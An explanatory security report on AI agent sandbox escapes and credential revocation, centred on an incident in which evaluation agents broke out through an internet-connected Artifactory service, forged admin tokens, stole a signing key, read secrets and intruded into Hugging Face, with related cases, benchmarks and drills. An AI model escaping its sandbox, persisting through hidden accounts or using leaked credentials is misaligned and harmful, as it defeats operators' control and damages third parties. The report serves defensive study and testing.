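Some security specialists consider the incident an ordinary design failure. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that it was "entirely unnecessary" to give the agents access to a caching proxy. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lessons about isolating code and limiting credentials are old, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. A security engineer who knew nothing about AI could have objected that OpenAI had connected a shared service to the internet, given many jobs the same login, and let a run continue after its responders had seen agents using that service to move through the network.

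OpenAI concludes more broadly that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust against models this capable, and it calls the incident a "warning shot". The agents found new flaws faster than OpenAI closed them, broke out of their containers and got into the production systems of a company that had its own defences. On this view, a sandbox without Artifactory would have had some other weakness, and the agents would eventually have found it. OpenAI has an interest in this reading because it makes the failure look less avoidable, but the events at Hugging Face and on July 19 support it.

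The design explanation fits the escape better. The only direct attempt to get out in OpenAI's account failed, and the agents escaped through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had connected to the internet. We can't tell from this how long a sandbox without such a service would have contained them, because the agent that OpenAI's controls blocked on July 9 had an easier route through Artifactory and so had little reason to keep trying to get past the block.

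## Incident reports: how long revocation took and what it missed

OpenAI revoked its agents' Artifactory credentials on July 5, about nine days after agents first gained administrator rights over the service, but agents had administrator rights again by July 13. The log in OpenAI's technical report lists times to the minute for most of these events.

### From the first administrator token to the July 5 revocation

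At 20:15 UTC on June 26, agents obtained a token with administrator rights over Artifactory. Within 22 minutes, they used it to create two administrator accounts. Those accounts would have let agents sign in again even if the token had expired or been revoked.

Responders traced the next day's alert to the agents, but on-call staff let the run continue. After the service crashed, OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5, found one of the unauthorised accounts and revoked the agents' credentials later that day. A rebuilt Artifactory was online by 01:16 on July 6, so revocation took at most five and a half hours, about 2.5% of the 221 hours since agents obtained the token.

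How the rest of the nine days divides between detection and decision depends on whether the June 27 alert counts as detection. It seems fair to count it, because the responders already knew that agents were moving through the network by way of Artifactory. The decision then took about eight days. But the responders didn't yet know about the administrator accounts, and if only that discovery counts, detection took nearly all of the nine days. Either way, a faster revocation procedure would have saved a few hours at most.

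OpenAI has given three dates for this revocation: July 4 in its talk at the Black Hat security conference, as summarised by Willison, July 5 in the technical report, and July 8 in the timeline in its August 26 post. These are eight, nine and twelve days after June 26. July 5 is the most credible because the technical report gives times for the events on either side of the revocation. In the July 8 entry, OpenAI writes that it "has now rebuilt" Artifactory, so the entry may only describe what had been done by then.

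The accounts also differ on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. Willison's summary gives July 16, and the technical report gives July 17. Neither difference changes the order of the main events.

### How agents regained administrator rights

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26, 20:15 | Agents obtain an administrator token |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the run continues |
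| July 5, after 19:50 | OpenAI revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory |
| July 9, 16:03 | Agents obtain tokens that last a year but lack administrator rights |
| July 13, 08:46 | Agents steal Artifactory's signing key and forge an administrator token |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| July 19, 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
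| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs |
| July 20, 00:55 | OpenAI deletes the account created on July 19 |

OpenAI's report describes no use of the old credentials after July 5, so the revocation apparently worked. The agents got back in through other flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI had also stopped giving new jobs the shared login, but four days later agents obtained year-long tokens without signing in. Revocation only cancels credentials that already exist, and the rebuilt service was still issuing new ones to agents that shouldn't have had them.

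The July 13 theft was worse. Only replacing the signing key would have stopped agents from forging more administrator tokens, and OpenAI didn't know that anyone had stolen the key.

Six days later, Artifactory still accepted tokens made with that key. On July 19, agents in a separate test run found the key material and code for forging tokens in Artifactory's cache, where earlier agents had left them, and used them to make a new administrator token. These agents ran on a different model, which Axios describes as part of the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. Shutting down every agent involved in the July 13 theft would not have ended the access. OpenAI also found that agents had copied the signing key to an outside site, so deleting the leftover files wouldn't have been enough either.

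### The response on July 19 and 20

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes after the July 19 alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. They also created the new administrator account 49 minutes before the shutdown began. At AISI, staff had stopped every run within an hour of an alert.

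OpenAI has since set a time limit for the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning. If responders can't show within 30 minutes of being paged that such an alert is false, they should pause the activity. Under that rule, a pause on July 19 would have come at about 12:33, two hours before agents read the secrets.

Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and shut down six pods. The log includes creation times for only three administrator accounts, two of them created in June, so outsiders can't calculate how long most of the 22 existed.

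Removing accounts doesn't cancel forged tokens. OpenAI made the tokens useless to the agents by cutting the sandboxes off from Artifactory and later removing the service from that environment. OpenAI hasn't published when it replaced the signing key or when it finished replacing the 956 secrets.

### What Hugging Face had to revoke

Agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and an agent posted the credentials to the shared message board 26 minutes later. According to the company's post-mortem, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the last recovered action was at 14:14 on July 13, about 57 and a half hours after the agents first obtained secrets. This is in line with Hugging Face's own figure of about two and a half days.

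Hugging Face announced on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agents had been inside for about three days by then, which would also put detection on Monday, July 13. The agents had done most of their work over the weekend. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

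By Monday, agents had taken credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, databases, code repositories, internal messaging and several cloud environments, as well as dozens of API keys for other companies' services. According to noze, one of the stolen credentials was for a shared account that had administrator rights over several clusters because of a configuration error made years earlier.

Hugging Face revoked and rotated the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also rebuilt the compromised machines, about a third of its infrastructure according to Mexico Business News. Ending some of the access probably required more than a new password or key. For example, agents had used the VPN credential to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. In many VPN systems, replacing the credential prevents new machines from joining but doesn't disconnect those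 that have already joined. Agents had also forged a token with Hugging Face's signing material, so the company faced the same problem as OpenAI.

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside its network and called Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident. The call came nine days after agents first took credentials from Hugging Face's servers. If Hugging Face had waited for OpenAI's call, those two credentials might have worked for another week.

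### Credentials that belonged to strangers

OpenAI could revoke only credentials for its own systems. On July 10, an agent found 14 working access tokens that belonged to Hugging Face users and allowed changes to their accounts. OpenAI's identity provider hadn't issued these tokens and had no record of them, so only the users or Hugging Face could cancel them.

The 14 tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The agents used user credentials like these in the attack, and they uploaded the first malicious dataset nearly 19 hours after finding the tokens. If Hugging Face had been scanning public datasets for its own tokens, it could have revoked them in that time, or long before. Revoking them might only have slowed the agents, which were good at finding exposed credentials. In May, agents working on an unrelated task had found six other exposed Hugging Face tokens.

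OpenAI reported on July 28 that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services during the incident. The agents used one account to relay network traffic and another to store files, and only read data in the remaining two. An agent found the storage account's login in a public archive of leaked text, and agents were uploading files 45 minutes later. OpenAI says it is notifying the services' owners, but each service still has to find the account and act.

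Exposed credentials can keep working for years. The security company GitGuardian reports that 64% of the valid credentials first found exposed in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for finding such credentials, but retesting whether a credential works is fairly direct evidence.

The outbound rule is more important when a token belongs to a stranger, because the operator can't revoke the token but can stop an agent in the sandbox from reaching the service that accepts it. The rule has to cover indirect paths too, because OpenAI's agents used strangers' tokens through Artifactory.

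### METR's stolen API key

METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its API keys in March. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that held a key for METR's account with an AI company. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled it. The attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it.

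The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR routinely runs large tests, so heavy use and error messages looked normal. Not all users could see rate-limited requests on the usage dashboard. The AI company had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

Once METR recognised that the usage didn't come from a test, it traced the key to the server. It then immediately revoked the researcher's access, stopped the server and replaced every credential on it. METR hasn't said how long this took. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had taken anything else.

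The attacker had also added their own login to the server. If METR had put a new API key there without noticing the login, the attacker could have taken that key too. Stopping the server removed that risk. Credential injection would have kept the key from the agent, although the attacker could still have run up charges through the proxy.

At a steady rate, $600,000 over three weeks is about $1,200 an hour. Revoking the credentials an hour faster would have saved about that much, while noticing the theft a week earlier would have saved about $200,000.

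### The Salesloft Drift tokens

The case that affected the most organisations began with human attackers and did not involve a sandbox. Drift is an AI sales chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift holds the tokens for those connections.

Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking campaigns, saw the attackers use them against Salesforce customers from August 8 until at least August 18. One of its analysts told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, so the number that had data stolen may be lower.

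Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and then revoked all of Drift's connections to Salesforce, as Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports. The revocation covered both access and refresh tokens.

This didn't cover everything the attackers could reach. On August 9, they had used stolen tokens to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through a separate Drift connection. According to the cloud security company Wiz, Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every service connected to Drift, not only Salesforce.

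The attackers also searched the stolen Salesforce data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Salesloft said that finding these was their main aim, according to Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* (2025). A customer might have pasted such a key into a support request years earlier. Salesloft could cancel the Drift tokens centrally, but each customer had to search its own records and replace any credentials it found.

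### Response times compared

Detection here runs from the first known misuse to the moment the organisation recognised or was alerted to it.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Revocation | What revocation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, administrator token of June 26 | About 1 day, to the June 27 alert | About 8 days | At most 5.5 hours | Flaws that let agents obtain new credentials |
| OpenAI, signing key stolen on July 13 | 6 days and 3 hours | 5.5 hours, until OpenAI began stopping the runs | One account deleted 7 hours later; key replacement not published | Forged tokens, which deleting accounts doesn't cancel |
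| Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | About 2.5 days | Agents shut out on July 13 | Began with the response; wider rotation continued afterwards | Exposed tokens for other companies' services |
| METR's API key | About 3 weeks | Not published | "Immediately"; duration not published | Nothing known |
| Salesloft Drift tokens | Up to 11 days, to August 19 | Not published | Soon after August 19; exact duration not published | Credentials in the stolen customer data |

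None of these organisations has published a measurement of how long revocation took. OpenAI comes closest, but it reports when staff deleted an account or brought a new service online, not when every system had stopped accepting the old credential.

The five rows also overrepresent slow responses, because an organisation that notices a stolen key within minutes and cancels it usually has no incident to report. The table is therefore better evidence of how time is spent when a response fails than of how long responses usually take.

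### Whether faster revocation would have helped

Detection was the longest stage in four of the five rows. In OpenAI's June case, the decision took longest. For the stolen signing key, detection took about 92% of the time between the theft and the deletion of the July 19 account. Even METR's three weeks was short compared with the figure GitGuardian cites from a 2025 IBM report, in which breaches that began with stolen credentials took up to 186 days to identify.

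In the June case, OpenAI could have revoked the administrator token on June 27, two days before the agents first ran their own code inside Artifactory. But the agents had been reaching the internet without administrator rights since May, and they did so again after the July 5 revocation. Earlier revocation would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face unless OpenAI had also closed the route through Artifactory.

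The July 13 key theft came too late to affect how agents got into Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its agents' attacks on its own infrastructure didn't contribute to that intrusion. A quicker response would still have helped OpenAI itself. Replacing the key at any point in the six days before July 19 would have made the leftover copy useless, though OpenAI would have needed to know about the theft. Stopping the runs within two and a half hours of the alert would have protected the 956 secrets, and OpenAI only had to act on the alert to do that.

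Revocation alone would have done little at Hugging Face, because even if the company had replaced its first leaked credentials within an hour, the agents could have used the same flaw to read the replacements. The company had to close the flaw at the same time, and it could do neither until it noticed the attack. Faster detection could have limited the damage considerably, because the agents took about 18 hours to get from the first leaked secrets to administrator rights over several clusters.

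OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left time to stop the runs and warn Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved this monitoring when it already knew about the incident, so the result may overstate how well it would detect a different kind of attack.

Salesloft had the best opportunity for early revocation. The attackers had stolen the tokens by the end of June but didn't use them against customers until August 8, at least 38 days later. Revoking the tokens in July would have prevented the whole campaign, but Salesloft would have had to discover the theft or replace tokens routinely. By August 19, faster revocation could have prevented little harm, and the customers' own passwords and cloud keys had become the more urgent problem.

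## Tests and measurements of the controls

A simple test, such as a web request from inside the sandbox or a call with a just-revoked token, would have revealed many of the failures in the incident reports. Few organisations have published the results of such tests, and several of them found that the control wasn't working.

### Restrictions that existed only on paper

Amazon trains coding models in a sandbox service called Sandman, which created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks of production use. Its operators could label a pod as having no outbound access, but *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six pods with that label reached the internet in a live check. The label did not block traffic by itself. Only a patched version of the program that creates pods installed the blocking rules, and these six pods evidently came from an unpatched version. The program now rejects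 the label unless it also installs the rules.

Another live check at Amazon showed that pods with working outbound rules still accepted commands from an unrelated pod on the same cluster. Because the rules allow replies to incoming connections, that pod could have read a sandbox's files and passed them on. The sandboxes now require a token with every command and accept connections only from the training system and their own host machine.

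According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, an agent's job runs without the sandbox if the sandbox software is missing or lacks the necessary privileges. The job can then reach anything its host machine can reach, and the only sign is a warning in the job log. An administrator can turn on a setting that makes such jobs fail instead, but it only checks for a command with the right name. A project that supplies its own container image or setup script controls what that command does, so GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation there and suggests a firewall on the host as a backstop. Setup scripts are another gap because GitLab runs them outside the sandbox with the user's access tokens present.

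An automated audit that reads only the settings would miss problems like these. LatticeFlow's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)*, for example, passes or fails an agent's environment based on whether it is configured with an allowlist, and its documentation says it "does not verify runtime enforcement". A similar check at Amazon would have passed all six pods.

Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found misconfigurations that models had used in its own sandboxes, though it doesn't say how many. The monitors found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's standard sandbox to reach something outside. This kind of search can only find gaps that a model has already used. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself, and it now wants staff and outside testers to verify it before every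 cybersecurity evaluation.

### What restrictions cost in completed tasks

The largest controlled experiment, *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), measures how much work agents still get done under restrictions. Twelve agents attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark three times under each of three policies. The first policy gave agents administrator rights and an open network. The second took away the administrator rights. The third added a default-deny proxy with 205 permitted domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed further privileges.

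| Agent | Success, no restrictions (%) | Success, no administrator rights (%) | Success, all restrictions (%) | Change in cost, first to third policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 72.3 | 74.2 | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 74.9 | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0 | 65.2 | 63.3 | +23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0 | 65.9 | 67.8 | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5 | 68.2 | 65.2 | +35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 63.3 | +33% |
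| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4 | 60.3 | 55.1 | +21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 | +31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 60.3 | 54.7 | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9 | 56.6 | 53.9 | +16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6 | 46.8 | 44.2 | +36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9 | 45.3 | 40.4 | +34% |

Every agent completed fewer tasks under the full restrictions and cost more to run. Average success across the 12 agents fell from 73.7% to 59.4%. Most of that loss came from removing administrator rights, which alone lowered the average to 61.4%. The third policy lowered it by only about two more points, and four agents did slightly better under it than under the second. The network rule therefore probably accounts for little of the lost success, but this is uncertain because no agent ran with the network rule alone.

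The third policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. Six of those required the agent to write to a place that was now read-only. Only one failed because of the network alone: it needed a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the list of permitted sites. For the rest, the agents could get what they needed from a permitted site or do without it.

Working around the restrictions takes time and money, however. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the full restrictions. The restrictions roughly tripled the agent's median cost on both tasks. Its success rate stayed the same on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't install it. Across the whole benchmark, agents that failed usually ran out of time or submitted a wrong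 solution rather than giving up early.

The experiment counts blocked actions, which aren't quite rule violations because the agents hadn't been told the rules. Under the full restrictions, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records contained at least one blocked action. The network restrictions blocked connections in 500 runs, about a quarter, with an average of 10.5 per affected run and 171 in one run. About 62% of the blocked connections went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Some of these repeats came from installation software retrying automatically, but the records don't show which ones were deliberate attempts by an agent.

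These results apply to a generous allowlist that included all of `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, where anyone can rent storage, so much data could still have left by permitted routes. A list as short as acme's would presumably cause more tasks to fail. Davidovich and colleagues also state that they measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how well they protect.

### What outbound controls changed for attackers

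Evidence on protection comes from professional red-teamers and is less precise. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team assessed "multiple" agents over six months, but it doesn't give the exact number. Most were assistants that employees reached through a chat service. Missing outbound controls were one of four weaknesses the team repeatedly found in the agents it exploited.

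When an agent had tight outbound controls, the attackers couldn't open a direct connection to its machine. They had to work by persuading the agent, which was slower and less reliable because the agent would start refusing and they would have to restart the session and rebuild its cooperation. They still got credentials out in some cases, because the agent could read them and repeated them in the chat, which the network controls allowed. NVIDIA concludes that agents should not be able to access secrets at all.

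IBM's researchers examined two systems in 2025, an assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub and a platform on which customers build their own agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that the testers took control of a container in each. On the bug-fixing assistant, they connected the container to their own server and could then upload more tools and read copies of customers' code from the company's cloud storage. The agent-building platform placed no restrictions on outbound connections. The monitoring the developers relied on didn't flag the activity, because it came from a trusted internal service.

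A default-deny rule would have blocked the connection to the testers' server, but it might not have protected the cloud storage, which was inside the company's network. IBM and NVIDIA agree on how attackers use an open connection, but neither shows how much such a rule would reduce the attackers' success rate. IBM didn't repeat the attacks with the rule in place, and NVIDIA doesn't report how often its team succeeded with and without one.

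### Start-up time, outages and upkeep

In Amazon's tests, installing network rules raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. The extra 1.5 seconds covers both the outbound rules and those that restrict incoming connections, so the outbound rules alone add less time. An average training run at Amazon used about 26,000 sandboxes, so the added waiting totals nearly 11 hours. Since thousands of sandboxes run at once, the run itself is delayed far less.

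Denying network access can also change the result of a test. Yan and colleagues checked 500 known correct solutions to programming tasks, and 11 of them (2.2%) got a different verdict when the sandbox had no outbound access. A changed verdict matters in training because the model may get no reward for correct work. Before training on a task, Amazon now checks that the task's known solution passes under the network settings the run will use.

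A fault in the proxy can stop work entirely. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a June 3, 2026 change to the default agent settings that required a type of connection GitLab's egress proxy didn't support. New projects with the default setup couldn't start any agent jobs while the sandbox was on, but projects with custom setups kept working. An outage like this gives people a reason to switch the sandbox off, and an operator who does so in a hurry may forget to switch it back on.

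Nobody seems to have published how many hours maintaining an allowlist takes, but the benchmark gives some idea of the work. The official solutions to its 89 tasks use 30 outside domains. The benchmark's creators adapted their list of 205 domains from the default for Claude Code on the web, and it contained only nine of those 30. An operator who wanted the solutions to run unchanged would have had to review and add the other 21. GitLab offers an optional list of about 170 domains that saves some of this effort.

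### Testing the network rule

acme can test its rule with harmless requests to a small website that it runs outside its own network. The site keeps a log of everything that arrives. The log matters because a firewall may let a request out and block only the reply, which looks like a successful block from inside the sandbox. The requests below fit acme's policy, with the last row for the variant in which packages come from an internal mirror.

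| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Fetch PyPI's index page for pillow | Works |
| Download the shop project from GitHub | Works |
| Send a short prompt to the model's API | Works |
| Fetch a page from the test site through the proxy | 403 error, nothing in the site's log |
| Fetch the same page without using the proxy | No connection, nothing in the log |
| Connect to the test site by its numeric address, on several ports | No connection, nothing in the log |
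| Look up a new name under the test site's domain | No query reaches acme's DNS server |
| Contact the cloud provider's metadata address | No connection |
| Fetch a page from a different GitHub project | 403 error |
| Fetch a page from the test site, starting from the package mirror | No connection, nothing in the log |

The test needs allowed requests as well as forbidden ones, because if a fault leaves the sandbox with no network, every forbidden request fails and the rule appears to work perfectly. The test should run under the agent's user account, and again from a child process, because a rule may cover only some processes. acme should also run it during setup and on any other machine the agent is supposed to use or attack. At Irregular, several of the open connections were on the target machines.

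The last row tests a permitted service. acme can't test for flaws that nobody has found, but it can log in to the mirror as an administrator and try to reach the test site from there. This takes a minute and doesn't require breaking into anything. The same test at OpenAI would presumably have shown that Artifactory could reach unrelated websites.

An operator has to repeat the test because the configuration keeps changing. Davidovich and colleagues ran a similar set of requests, including attempts to get around the rules, in every sandbox before the agent started, and they threw away and replaced any sandbox that failed. Yan and colleagues describe a check inside each grading pod that compares the pod's actual network access with the declared setting. In Docker's cloud sandboxes, an operator can attempt a connection with one command and read the policy's decision with the next.

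Testing a sample of sandboxes is much less reliable for finding faults than testing every one. Amazon found its fault by testing only six pods because the fault affected all of them. If one sandbox in 100 lacked its rules, testing six at random would find it only about 6% of the time, and acme would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one.

Passing the test shows only that these particular routes are closed. OpenAI's three failed requests on July 6 were also correct results, but agents found another way through the same service within two days. Anthropic therefore asks outside evaluators to have the model under test try to escape before the real evaluation begins. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt, which takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This tests for unknown flaws better than any fixed list of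 requests, but a model that fails to escape in a few attempts may still escape at some point in thousands of later runs.

### How long a deleted key keeps working

Revocation is easier to measure, since the tester only has to keep using a credential after cancelling it. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026), of the security company Aikido, did this ten times with a common type of Google key. Each time, Leon created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, although Google told users in a dialog that a deleted key could no longer make requests.

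One minute after the key was deleted, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, because the deletion had reached some of Google's servers but not others. Success rates also varied by location. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 32% from Southeast Asia. A tester who tried the key two or three times and saw it fail could easily have wrongly concluded that it had stopped working completely.

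Other credentials stopped working much sooner. Google's newer keys for its Gemini models took about a minute, and its service account keys took about five seconds. Leon cites an earlier finding of four seconds for Amazon's cloud keys. Google at first declined to change anything, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. None of these tests involved an agent, but agents hold the same kinds of keys.

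Ten trials aren't enough to establish a maximum. If the next deletion is like the earlier ones, it has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all ten. Leon advises people to assume 30 minutes.

### Confirmation at one point and access at another

In larger systems, a revocation can reach some checkpoints but not others. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a test system with eight gateways, the checkpoints that decide whether an agent may use a tool. An identity provider sent CAEP revocation messages to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways.

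That receiver confirmed and stored every revocation, so the identity provider recorded each one as delivered, but none reached the receiver's four gateways. The gateways let through 112 of 225 calls that used the revoked authority, and each of those 112 calls wrote a file or a database entry. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second system that the researchers set up separately. When they repeated the test with a live agent, it made 344 calls after its access should have ended, and 145 of them changed something. When the link between the receiver and the gateways was intact, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after revocation.

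The share of about half reflects how Liu and colleagues divided the gateways, and they don't claim to know how often such a link fails in practice. The experiment does show that a confirmation from the receiver gives no information about the gateways. Even confirmations from all the gateways can be wrong. Only one of eight test cases was a complete revocation, but a rule that relied on gateway confirmations also classified five others as complete. A monitor that also checked for actual changes didn't wrongly classify any as complete.

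Revocation can also miss work that an agent has already queued. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, scheduled an operation and then shut down the agent's authority. The operation still went through in the three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the authority at its source. It failed in the four runs where the receiving service also had a block in place.

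### A revocation drill for acme

The drill borrows Leon's method and applies it to every service at once.

1. List every service that accepts the agent's credentials, including those it reaches through other agents.
2. Issue test credentials of the same types and lifetimes, with access only to harmless data. Issue a second set that nobody will revoke.
3. From a computer outside the sandbox, use both sets at every service once a second, and record the time and result. If a service has several gateways or regions, test each one.
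4. Leave one session open at each service, and queue a harmless job to run 10 minutes later.
5. Give the order to revoke the first set, and note the time. Staff follow their normal procedure.
6. Try to renew the revoked tokens. Keep sending requests for longer than the longest token lifetime, even after they start to fail.
7. For each service, subtract the time of the order from the time of the last success. The largest result is the time-to-revoke.

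The second set of credentials shows whether the revocation caused a failure. If both sets stop working at the same time, the service may be down or limiting requests. If the second set stops working after the order and does not recover, the procedure cuts off agents that acme meant to leave running.

Suppose the agent uses five services and the order to cancel its credentials comes at 14:00:00. An engineer cancels them one after another, taking 30 seconds for each. The delays after cancellation for the first four services come from Leon's article, with the median used for the older Google key. The delay for the fifth, an issue tracker, is invented.

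| Service | Credential cancelled at | Further delay | Last success | Time from the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud storage | 14:00:30 | 4 s | 14:00:34 | 34 s |
| Google Cloud, service account key | 14:01:00 | 5 s | 14:01:05 | 1 min 5 s |
| Gemini, newer key | 14:01:30 | 1 min | 14:02:30 | 2 min 30 s |
| Google Maps, older key | 14:02:00 | 16 min | 14:18:00 | 18 min |
| Issue tracker | 14:02:30 | 10 s | 14:02:40 | 2 min 40 s |

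The time-to-revoke is 18 minutes, although access to four of the five services ended in under three. If acme wrote a script that cancelled all five credentials as soon as the order was given, the figure would fall only to 16 minutes. Replacing the older Google key with a type that stops working within seconds would reduce it to 2 minutes and 40 seconds, without any script. acme could also keep the older key in a proxy outside the sandbox and cut off the agent there, though a stolen copy would still work until Google's servers stopped accepting it. With Leon's longest delay, the same drill would take 25 minutes.

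Staff also need to practice their part. BreakpointHQ's *Credential exposure drill*, an undated checklist with no named author, recommends a timed drill every quarter with a team that doesn't know the scenario in advance. Its five-minute target for disabling a user is a rule of thumb without supporting data.

### What nobody has measured

There seems to be no published measurement of how long revocation takes in an agent product in actual use. The nearest is a test of a laboratory prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), in which a program that approves agents' actions took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start refusing them after a revocation. The program checked for updates every five seconds, so those numbers mostly reflect that setting. The test covered one checkpoint and no outside services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) called revocation for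 agents "largely unsolved", particularly where one agent passes its access on to others, and nobody appears to have timed that case outside a laboratory.

The network rule still lacks a test that runs the same attacks on the same agents with the rule on and off. This would take fairly little work, since Davidovich and colleagues have released the software that applies their restrictions, and a researcher could add planted instructions to the tasks and count how often data gets out. The frequency of misconfiguration is also unknown. Amazon tested six pods, Anthropic gives no count, and GitLab's documentation doesn't include the share of agent jobs that run with only the warning in the log.

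## Published requirements and the disagreements over them

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all published new rules for their sandboxes in August 2026, and US agencies followed with guidance in October. Few measurements were available, so the rules mostly reflect what had gone wrong that summer. The three organisations set their rules for themselves and their partners, and the agencies' guidance is voluntary.

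### Rules the organisations set for themselves

Anthropic has the strictest network rule, which covers outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asks them to run cybersecurity evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys must stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator must verify this setup before every evaluation. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model goes beyond its declared scope.

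Anthropic also wants evaluators to write network limits into the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. Irregular's prompts made a false claim of this kind. Evaluators must also confirm that each challenge is solvable and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. None of these requirements apply to customers who use released models with the normal safeguards.

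Anthropic had begun tightening its own network before the incidents came to light. In April, its security team started a company-wide effort, and Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to it. Because of this work, Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic admits that the work failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

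OpenAI is changing the network around its research sandboxes to bar high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access. Two independent layers enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so an agent that takes over its sandbox still has to get past the cluster's controls. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

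As an exception, high-risk workloads may use a cached internet service if a specific workflow needs it. OpenAI can also let other research workloads fetch live pages through the service, case by case. The service sounds much like the web cache that agents used in May to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI promises to isolate, restrict or replace every service these workloads can still reach, but it doesn't explain whether this cache differs from the old one. Much of the plan was unfinished when OpenAI published it, including the tools for using its own models to test the network automatically.

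Of the three, only OpenAI states any times, and they apply to staff responses, not to revoking credentials. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. Responders to a severe alert then have 30 minutes before they should pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, agents could continue for an hour after detection, which is about 320 actions at the pace of the busiest day at Hugging Face. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

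AISI staff now have to justify internet access for cyber tests, which used to have it by default. AISI is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It hasn't ruled out internet access, because it still wants the tests to be realistic. It hasn't published a rule on credentials. AISI took an hour to stop its runs in July, but that time isn't a target.

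### Official and industry guidance

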